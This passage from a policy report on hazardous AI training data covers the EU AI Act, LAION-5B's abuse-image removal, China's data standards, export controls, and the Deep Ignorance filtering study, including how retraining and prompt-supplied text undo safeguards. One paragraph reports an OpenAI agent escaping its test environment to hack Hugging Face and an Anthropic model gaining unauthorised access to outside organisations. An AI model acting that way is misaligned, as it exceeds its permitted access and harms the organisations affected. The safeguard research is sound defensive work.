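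The compute threshold excludes many capable models from the safety duties. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For Apertus, the Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, that gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴,

which is below 10²⁵. The team behind Apertus documented its data anyway. Another developer could release a model of the same size under a free licence and owe the EU only a copyright policy and a summary, unless the Commission designated the model. Lenhart and colleagues also relay the criticism that better data and design can make a model more capable without more compute, and that a threshold may encourage developers to stay just below it.

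A more basic problem is that companies don't have to send the Model Report until after pretraining is over. Under the Code, companies are supposed to manage risk throughout development, but the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, and the Office may let them send the full version up to 15 working days later. If the Office then decides that a company should have filtered the corpus, the company would have to train the model again or try to remove the knowledge from it.

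One could also object that the Act regulates what a model can do and mostly ignores what it learned from. There is a good reason to focus on the finished model, because testing it can detect whether it is able to work out hazardous facts even after the documents stating them were removed. A law that only required filtering would miss this. But tests can miss capabilities too. If one is discovered later, a company can fix a model it runs itself but can't take back parameters it has published. Testing alone is therefore reasonable for closed models and riskier for open-weight models.

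### Do specialised biological models count?

All of these duties depend on a model being general-purpose. The Act defines this as displaying "significant generality" and being able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

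In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, Hopkins (2025), a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, warns that this seems to exclude models trained mainly on biological data. Chatbots might help more people attempt an attack, but Hopkins thinks biological models could make one far more destructive. One example is ESM3-large, a protein model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train.

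Hopkins proposes two ways to bring such models under the Act. The Commission could clarify that "language" includes protein and DNA sequences, since the guidelines don't limit the word to human language. Or it could apply the guidelines' exception for models that fail the rule of thumb but are still general. ESM3-large might qualify because it handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins.

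The proposal about language is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' reasoning. The guidelines single out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", whereas protein sequences can communicate little about anything other than proteins. They also treat a model that only generates music as too narrow, however much compute was used to train it. The exception is more promising, though a model that performs many tasks within biology may still seem narrow compared with a chatbot.

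The Act gives Hopkins some support. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for designating models with systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. Legislators evidently expected that such data could matter. But the annex applies only to models that already count as general-purpose, so the mention could refer just to a chatbot that also processes DNA sequences.

Even if this argument succeeded, the Commission would still have to designate ESM3-large as posing systemic risk before the safety duties applied, because the model used only about a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes such risk. Without a designation, the provider of a similar model under a free licence would need only the copyright policy and the summary. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

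### Enforcement and the AI omnibus

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Staffing may limit enforcement, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

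According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could be important here because a company's own staff are most likely to know that it skipped a hazard filter.

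In its first questions, the Commission asked some leading developers how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data or none, and the Commission contacted those that hadn't published the form. Nothing in the report suggests that it asked about hazardous training data.

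Two incidents over the summer made managing systemic risk more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

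The Office sent the two companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a developer or demanded a mitigation under these powers.

The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI omnibus, officially Regulation 2026/1744 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The Digital Omnibus on data is separate and has stalled in Parliament.

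The omnibus mainly delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. These bans apply to what a system produces, so they don't directly regulate training data. The reported changes leave the duties on training data and systemic risk in place.

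### Four documents, one developer's choice

The AI Act's safety duty is the only one so far that is triggered by hazard. But the trigger is the hazard of a whole model, and the Act has no rule for deciding which documents to remove. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore depend on the filter a developer chooses, and both are zero if the developer uses no filter.

Suppose a signatory is assembling a corpus for a model above the threshold. Document A, the open-access virology article, is probably on a site large enough for the public summary to name, but the summary won't mention the article itself. The developer may remove A along with other papers on how viruses adapt to new hosts. It may instead keep A, train the model to refuse dangerous questions and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

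The copyright policy should keep the pirated copy of B, the textbook chapter, out of the training data. If the developer buys a licence, it can cover the book in the public summary by ticking "text". A filter for hazardous laboratory techniques might catch the chapter, but the developer decides whether to run one.

The forum that hosts C may be too small to appear in the list of domains. The hobbyist describes dangerous chemistry but has no terrorist purpose, so a filter for terrorist content should leave the post in. If the developer filters for chemical weapons knowledge, C is the easiest of the four to recognise because it contains explicit instructions.

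Document D, the unpublished table of measurements on pathogen variants, would need only a general description in the summary, such as "biological data from a private source". One table would probably make little difference to a chatbot trained on trillions of words, so the developer's tests might not justify removing it. A specialised biological model could learn much more from D, but its developer may have no duties under the Act.

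## Laws that ban content from datasets: LAION-5B and China's training-data rules

The AI Act leaves developers to decide which documents are too dangerous to train on. Some laws instead prohibit material because of what it contains, regardless of who wrote it or whom it names. The criminal law on child sexual abuse images and China's security requirements for generative AI already apply such prohibitions to training data.

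### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the dataset in Robert Kneschke's copyright case. It contains about 5.85 billion links to images on the web, but not the images themselves. Each link comes with a caption and some automatically generated scores, such as how likely the image is to be sexually explicit. Anyone who wants to train on the images downloads them from the links. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the dataset.

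In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. David Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of technology. 404 Media reported a total of 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008.

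Such images are illegal in the US and most other countries (Axios, *Child abuse images found in AI training data*, 2023), so the team couldn't download the dataset and look through it. Thiel told Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the team instead picked the links with the most suspicious scores and captions and sent the addresses to PhotoDNA. This Microsoft service fetches each image, reduces it to a numerical fingerprint and compares this with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material and confirmed or rejected each match.

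The team then used the confirmed images to find others. LAION-5B includes a mathematical description of what each picture shows, so the researchers could search for entries that resembled the confirmed ones. They found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. They also used a classifier from the child-safety group Thorn to look for images that nobody had catalogued yet. About 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, so the true number of images was higher than their count. Thiel guessed that it was two to five times higher.

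LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added that Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure, required immediate deletion of the material. The same right covered the hobbyist's name in document C.

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied 16.2 million fingerprints, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had fingerprinted every image in the dataset early in 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. Many of the other removed links probably no longer worked by then.

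LAION also removed entries that a classifier scored as more than 95% likely to be unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. This filter removed about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for every link on the fingerprint lists. Some may have been illegal images that nobody had catalogued, but most were surely lawful. LAION's original filters had missed the known images, and it concluded that filters alone weren't reliable enough.

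### Why the ban worked, and where it didn't

The law had an effect here because possessing the images is itself a crime. Nobody had to show that a model trained on them would do harm, or that LAION had a bad purpose. Because expert bodies keep lists of digital fingerprints of known images, a developer can comply without judging any image for itself. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every known image during the original crawl if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. When the findings came out, LAION took the dataset offline without waiting for a court order.

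The ban also made it harder to find out what the dataset contained. Researchers are not allowed to search for such images, and anyone who comes across one may have to report it, so for a long time the evidence was only anecdotal. Thiel also pointed out that the laws were written for people who collect such images intentionally, and that nobody was quite sure how liable they make someone with a thousand illegal images among almost six billion.

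The trained models were harder to deal with. Thiel believed they caused most of the harm, but nine days after the report he knew of no platform that had taken one down.

Correcting a public dataset was also awkward, because a change log showing which links had been removed would serve as a directory of illegal images. LAION removed those links along with millions of other entries, so comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal which few were illegal.

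### China's rules for training data

Since 2023, China has required companies to file their generative AI services with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion. National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, sets out the safety assessment that companies submit when they file. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, has largely the same rules on training data and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would find it harder to launch a service.

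The standard has four checks on the content of training data:

1. Before collecting from a source, the company examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not collect from that source. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset.
2. After collecting, it samples the source again and applies the same limit.
3. It filters everything that remains, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
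4. It tests the result. People examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software examines at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.

The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it every week.

The duties on provenance are stricter than any in the AI Act. An assessor samples at least 1,000 items from the data a company collected itself and checks for a record of when and where the company got each one. The assessor checks another 100 items to confirm that their owners had not declared them off limits, for example in robots.txt. A company may use data it buys only if the seller makes commitments about the data's source, quality and safety. The draft of a companion standard on pretraining data, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024),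 would require companies to record the source of every sample, such as the web page's address, and the results of their risk checks.

A European regulator with records like these could check whether a corpus contained a particular virology paper, whereas under the AI Act it might get only a general description of the corpus.

### Whether the Chinese rules cover weapons

The 2025 standard lists 31 risks, and knowledge of weapons isn't one of them. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, the promotion of terrorism, and obscenity. Nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unhelpful for sensitive services. A page of attack instructions might count as endangering national security, or as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative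 regulations", but a paper on how a virus adapts to new hosts almost certainly wouldn't fall under either heading.

The general provisions of TC260-003 included an instruction for companies to pay attention to the risk that AI could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the instruction was outside the list of risks that companies test for, and the 2025 standard has no general provisions chapter.

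China's detailed procedure for training data doesn't mention weapons, but its separate AI Safety Governance Framework does. According to DLA Piper's *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), the first version barred developers from training on sensitive data about missiles or about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) explains that version 2.0, from September 2025, repeats the ban. The framework isn't binding and has no procedure for applying the ban. It also doesn't appear to explain which data is sensitive, which is the hard part.

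TC260-003 and the framework could merge. The same committee issued both, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the framework into binding standards faster than the United States would with similar guidance.

Adding weapons to the list of risks wouldn't be enough, though, because the numerical limits suit common content. In the earlier example, 100 hazardous documents in a million make up 0.01% of the corpus, far below the 5% limit for a source. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them (0.9999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), and even a sample with 160 hazardous documents would pass. LAION-5B would have passed on its abuse images, since the 1,008 confirmed links made up 0.000017% of it. The duty to filter everything would still apply, but the tests couldn't show whether the filter had worked.

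The 5% limit could also remove too much. If regulators defined hazardous biology broadly, a virology journal might exceed the limit, and the company would have to exclude the whole journal.

### What outsiders know about compliance

By the end of February 2026, 796 generative AI services had completed the filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. This shows that the companies submitted their paperwork, but it is weak evidence of what their corpora contain, since outsiders can't inspect the data.

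Most of the known enforcement concerns missing assessments and illegal outputs. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that regulators in Shanghai found several platforms that had skipped mandatory security assessments and then generated content that included pornography and violence. The companies had to make corrections, and some services were suspended during the review. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, faced prosecution over pornographic content that its AI generated. Training data may get more attention now. domain-b's *China launches 4-month AI audit targeting data security and misuse risks* (2026) reported that a national campaign that began in April 2026 was expected to look at where companies get their data.

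The translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, are unsure how enforceable its stricter measures are. They cite intense competition and how quickly Chinese companies release new models. Some Chinese developers also voluntarily filter out weapons knowledge.

### Could a ban on hazardous text work the same way?

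The record-keeping would be the easiest part to apply to hazardous knowledge. A record of each document's source is useful whatever a regulator is looking for, and keeping one takes little effort if the developer starts when it crawls the data.

A ban on possessing child abuse images is much harder to extend to hazardous knowledge. Only the police and child-protection bodies have a legitimate reason to view such images, but medical libraries routinely hold virology papers. How hazardous a paper is depends on who reads it and what else they know. Legislators would have to exempt so many people that the offence would depend mostly on the holder's purpose, and an AI developer's purpose is normally lawful.

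Britain has something close to such an offence. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. The courts have narrowed this to information that by its nature is designed to give practical help, so a train timetable doesn't count, and most virology wouldn't either. Academic research is also a reasonable excuse. Explicit instructions are the only hazardous knowledge that clearly falls within the offence.

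Developers already use fingerprints to find near-copies of text. A good fingerprint still matches a document with a changed headline or a missing paragraph, but not a paraphrase or a translation. PhotoDNA can usually recognise a resized image, but a reworded protocol would match nothing on the list and be just as dangerous. If the hazard comes from combining ten harmless papers, there is no single document to put on a list.

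No expert body keeps an agreed list of hazardous texts, and one that did would have to guard it closely. Anyone with the list and a copy of the corpus could fingerprint every document and use the matches to find the hazardous ones. Hiding the real targets among harmless entries, as LAION did, might help, but it would also remove more harmless text from the dataset.

A list could still be useful for a small set of documents. If specialists agreed on a few hundred papers from the high-risk core that Marshall and colleagues describe, developers could remove verbatim copies of those papers with almost no false positives. Developers would still need a filter for everything else.

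Hazardous text is easier to audit than illegal images because researchers may lawfully look for it. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, for example, were able to search the Apertus data for weapons-related terms and publish the counts. Making it an offence to possess such text, without a generous research exemption, would end audits like that.

### The EU's rule on terrorist content

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online is probably the closest European law to a ban on hazardous text. It lets national authorities order a hosting service, such as a social network, to remove terrorist content within one hour. Weapons instructions count as terrorist content only if they serve a terrorist purpose, so authorities have to assess the true purpose of material presented as education or research.

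The regulation doesn't cover a private training corpus, because it applies to hosting services, which store what their users upload and make it available to the public. An authority could order a platform for sharing datasets to remove a dataset that contained an attack manual. Otherwise the regulation affects training data only indirectly. A crawler can't collect a manual from a forum that has already deleted it, but an archive such as Common Crawl may have copied it before the deletion.

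A document's purpose may also be unclear from its text. If a terrorist group reposts a chapter of a chemistry textbook with a call to violence, the repost may be terrorist content while the textbook stays lawful, even though a model would learn the same chemistry from either.

### Export controls on technical information

Export-control law describes hazardous knowledge much more precisely. The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation lists goods with both civilian and military uses, including certain pathogens, toxins and laboratory equipment. It also controls "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use particular listed goods. Exporters need authorisation to send such information outside the EU or put it on a server for people abroad to read. Authorities can also require authorisation for unlisted information if they tell the exporter that it may be meant for weapons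 of mass destruction.

Two exemptions exclude most of a language model's training data from the controls. The first covers information in the public domain, which here means information available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright doesn't count as such a restriction, so a textbook sold in bookshops is in the public domain for this purpose. The second covers basic scientific research, if it is aimed mainly at new knowledge rather than a practical result.

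A Dutch case shows how narrow the remaining area is. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending an American journal a manuscript on how bird flu might spread between mammals. Fouchier applied under protest, the government granted the licence, and the journal published the paper. A court agreed in 2013 that the work wasn't exempt as basic research, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. The licence mattered only before publication, because afterwards the findings were in the public domain and any crawler could copy them.

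The three sets of rules treat the four documents quite differently:

| Document | China's 2025 standard | EU terrorist content regulation | EU export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the virology article | Allowed | Exempt as research | Exempt because it is public |
| B, the pirated textbook chapter | Excluded for infringing copyright | Exempt as education | Exempt because the book is on sale |
| C, the hobbyist's post | Name may need consent; chemistry possibly covered by the catch-all for illegal content | Covered only if the purpose is terrorist | Exempt because it is public |
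| D, the unpublished table | Allowed, if the supplier vouches for it | Not covered, because it isn't public | May need a licence to leave the EU |

Export control is the only one of the three that might stop D because of what the table could help someone do. The laboratory would need a licence to send the table to a developer in California if the measurements were specific enough to help someone develop or produce a listed pathogen and didn't count as basic research. A developer in Paris could normally receive it without a licence, because the data would never leave the EU.

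## Deep Ignorance: an experiment in filtering text about biological threats

Export controls describe dangerous information precisely, but they stop applying once it is public, and language models learn mostly from public text. Even without a law requiring it, a developer can search its own training data and delete hazardous text. The most thorough public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They released the study in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published it that year.

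Deep Ignorance compares several language models trained from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on the same text after a filter had removed material related to biological weapons. The models were otherwise identical, so differences in their knowledge should come from the filter. Several frontier developers had mentioned filters of their own by then, but none had published how much text those filters removed or how well they worked.

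### A word list, then a classifier

For examples of what the filter should remove, the team drew on a collection of scientific papers that the developers of WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, supply to researchers. The collection contains 24,453 papers on topics related to biological threats and 66,360 on other biology.

The first stage of the filter is a word list. The team used a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to search 15,231 of the threat-related papers for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. In a second pass, the model removed terms unrelated to biological risk. The team then kept only terms that were common enough in the threat-related papers compared with the other biology papers, which left 6,178. Many are everyday medical vocabulary. A random sample that O'Brien and colleagues printed includes "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics"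 and "immunosuppressive therapies".

A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. About 91% of documents pass at this point, and the check is simple enough to run without the expensive chips used for AI.

The second stage is a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, that the team trained to recognise threat-related text. It classifies only documents that the word list has flagged. Its 198,184 training examples included the scientific papers. Because hazardous facts on the web can also appear in lecture notes or exam questions, the team had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added web pages that the word list had flagged and Llama had labelled.

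The classifier gives each passage a probability of being threat-related. If one passage in a long document exceeds the threshold, the filter removes the whole document. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, or just over 1%. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main training phase. The team released a model trained that way but left it out of its main table of scores, so it is hard to tell how much a less strict filter would achieve.

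Training had two phases. The models first learned from 500 billion tokens of web pages, then from 50 billion tokens of better text with more science in it. The study concentrates on two versions of the filter:

- The **strong filter** uses the word list alone in both phases and deletes everything it flags. This removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second.
- The **weak filter** is the same in the first phase but adds the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The team filled the gap with documents that the word list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same.

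The first phase drew on about 410 million documents, so either version deleted roughly 35 million of them. That is comparable to the number of papers in the entire biomedical literature, and Marshall and colleagues estimate that only a tiny fraction of that literature is hazardous.

Running both filtering stages on all the data would add only 0.83% to the compute used to train one model. About half of that was for generating rewritten examples for the classifier, which a developer wouldn't have to repeat for a larger corpus.

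### What the filter got wrong

The team tested the word list on documents they had set aside, and it caught 98% of the threat-related ones. Only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were threat-related, depending on the test set. These figures imply that it flagged between 50% and 70% of the harmless documents. That rate is high partly because most of the harmless documents in the test were biology papers, or web pages that the word list had already flagged once.

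The real corpus is much easier to filter, because most of it has nothing to do with biology. The word list flagged 8.42% of the corpus, so its false-positive rate there can't be much more than 8%. Recall of 98% with a false-positive rate of 8% is far better than any legal trigger in the earlier sections would achieve.

In the earlier example of 100 hazardous documents in a million, though, the word list would remove about 84,200 documents, including 98 of the 100 hazardous ones.

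The 98% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the test documents came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, and nobody has measured recall on the web pages. O'Brien and colleagues thought labeling enough of the pages would take too much work. They infer from the models' low scores that recall was high enough, and they accept that the false-positive rate is probably high.

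The paper's samples of deleted documents support this. The classifier reviewed and still rejected an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020 because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied, and a set of English-to-French translation exercises. The exercises may have been misclassified because the classifier was trained only on English.

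Losing the basketball article does little harm, but the samples also include a paper on hepatitis B patients, an article on combining antibiotics to overcome drug resistance, and a report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. These documents would improve a medical model. They are also more typical of what the filter removed, since most of the documents deleted in the second phase came from a collection of scientific papers.

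### Tests that a model can't pass by guessing

The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions with four options each. They cover background knowledge such as how researchers use viruses to carry genes into cells. The team stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the questions, and used the rest of its budget for filtering experiments.

Multiple-choice questions often contain clues to their answers. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test, while random guessing would score 25%. Three large models given only the options, without the questions, scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore do quite well without knowing any relevant biology, which would make the filter look less effective than it was.

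To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also used 1,076 questions to make a second test, called a cloze test, in which the options never appear side by side. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice.

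The correction mattered because the model with the strong filter still scored 49% on the 405 removed questions, compared with about 35% on the remaining 868.

The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give about 25% on the first three tests. MMLU is a standard exam covering 57 subjects. The last column is the average of the MMLU score and the scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

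| Training data | Threat-related knowledge, multiple choice | Threat-related knowledge, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier in both phases | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, the filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The remaining half could come from knowledge that got through the filter, or from clues in the answer options that the three large models hadn't used.

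Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter hardly changed it. The higher average score with the weak filter comes mostly from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

Another possible explanation for the low scores is that the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the models bad at exams. To check, the team further trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions screened with the word list. Both models gained about two points on the threat-related questions, and the gap of almost ten points between them remained.

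### Filtering compared with later safeguards

Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add to a finished model by training it so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it deals with a forbidden topic. When nobody had altered the models afterward, the two approaches worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on the multiple-choice test and filtering slightly better on the cloze test.

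Filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the later safeguards did. After up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, the filtered models had gained knowledge of the subject but still had less than the unfiltered model. Further training for unrelated purposes didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it soon undid circuit breaking.

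How much this protects a model depends on who is retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that anyone able to do a little retraining could cheaply do more. They think finding good training text would be harder, since WMDP and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble. But they don't know how much of such material someone would need.

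Some of the publicity went further than the evidence. In the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, says the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in EleutherAI's own summary, where they claim resistance to retraining but not robustness. They don't expect a filter to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data, but they hope it is enough against people who have little of it.

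The team also tried adding false information. They had a model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors and included the results in the second phase of training, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the scores on threat-related questions. The team suspects that even false biology helped the models guess the answers.

Filtering may also work better against facts than against bad behaviour. When two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, so removing them leaves a gap, whereas it needs no special knowledge to be rude or overly obliging. If they are right, China's training-data standard, which lists obscenity and discrimination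 but not weapons knowledge, applies filtering to the kind of text where it works least well.

### Later experiments disagree about durability

Later tests of filtering on other subjects have had less encouraging results. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They trained models of up to about one billion parameters after removing the most medical 20% of the corpus. They then measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on to predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens.

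The models in *Deep Ignorance* hadn't caught up after 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which probably takes much less text than learning the facts in them. Medicine is also a far broader subject than biological threats. Neither number measures how much retraining filters in general can withstand. It is clearer that filtering alone became no more durable as the models grew, since the smallest model in *DETER* needed about 130,000 tokens to catch up, slightly more than the largest.

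Glarou and Jaggi had more success when they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, adding one such training step after every 50 ordinary ones. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The smallest model needed only three times as many, so this defence may be stronger for larger models. It had little effect on general text, but it harmed the largest model's performance in biology more than filtering alone did.

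This method requires a developer to keep the hazardous documents and train against them. A law ordering developers to destroy such documents would prevent them from using the method.

Results are also mixed for biological models, which learn from sequences instead of prose. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) suggests that filtering would have larger effects in models trained for longer.

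*Bergson* (2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers further trained the released, strongly filtered model on threat-related papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its test performance. Removing the tokens that contributed most reduced performance about 21 times as much as removing tokens at random. A future filter might therefore be able to remove only a few passages from a paper, though the experiment covered only a small amount of retraining.

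### Information that the model reads later

The main limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned in training if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a test of 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of 1,000 threat-related papers. In the closed-book version, the models saw only the question, and the filtered models did little better than guessing. In the open-book version, the prompt also included the abstract, and the filtered models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model. A search tool has the same effect because it puts web pages into the prompt.

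Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped on the open-book test. Models with both safeguards often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also improved resistance to two other kinds of attack but made little difference in the remaining tests. But none of the safeguards held up when the researchers combined further training with the open-book test.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool gives an attacker limited help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This is reasonable if the model only finds and repeats a page. The argument is weaker for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, work out which ones apply to a problem and help carry out a plan, because such an agent saves a great deal of work even for someone who could have read every paper.

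The limit matters most for open-weight models, which also most need filtering, because whoever downloads one decides what to put in the prompt and which tools to connect.

The same ability could be useful in a model that runs on a company's servers. The company could train one filtered model for everyone and let only vetted scientists connect it to a database of dual-use papers. This would provide something like the tiers of access that Marshall and colleagues propose, without the cost of training a second model.

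### How far the result applies to frontier models

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small. Each took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, roughly a three-hundredth of the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. They would not even count as general-purpose under the European Commission's rule of thumb. They also contained less knowledge than other models of similar size. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the corrected multiple-choice test, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, scored 65%.

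Scale could make filtering less effective. If recall really is 98%, the filter misses one hazardous document in 50. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens with the same composition would contain about 18 times as many missed documents as the one in the experiment, and a larger model can memorise a fact from fewer mentions. But a frontier company could afford a much better classifier and run it on every document. O'Brien and colleagues call for experiments on larger models, which would show whether the effect of filtering grows or shrinks with size.

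The study may also overstate how well filtering would work in practice, because the team built the word list and the classifier from WMDP's collection of papers, which WMDP's developers also used to write some of the test questions. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can remove a subject when its designers have thousands of good examples of it. A company would find it harder to filter out material about a danger that nobody has catalogued.

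A model that scores low on background questions may still be able to help with an attack. The test covers facts, while real misuse might depend on interpreting images, using tools or solving problems in a laboratory, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Removing the facts probably makes a model less helpful to an attacker, but the experiment can't show by how much.

A bigger uncertainty is whether a sufficiently capable model could work out some of the missing facts from the general biology and chemistry that the filter leaves in the corpus. The model in the earlier experiment did this on a small scale when it identified Paris from distances alone. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were probably too weak to do much of this reasoning, so their ignorance is little evidence that a filtered frontier model would be ignorant too. Removing enough basic science to prevent such reasoning would make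 a model much less useful to scientists.

Even the existing filter hinders defensive research, and the general tests are badly suited to measuring this because they cover common sense, reading and academic subjects mostly outside biology. Vaccine researchers need specialist virology, which is close to what the threat-related questions measure. Some of WMDP's questions, for example, concern the viruses used in gene therapy. A lower score on the threat-related questions therefore indicates better security but also a model that is less useful for medical research. *DETER* found a similar effect on a neighbouring subject, as removing medical text also made the models noticeably worse at biology questions.

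### What the filter would do with documents A to D

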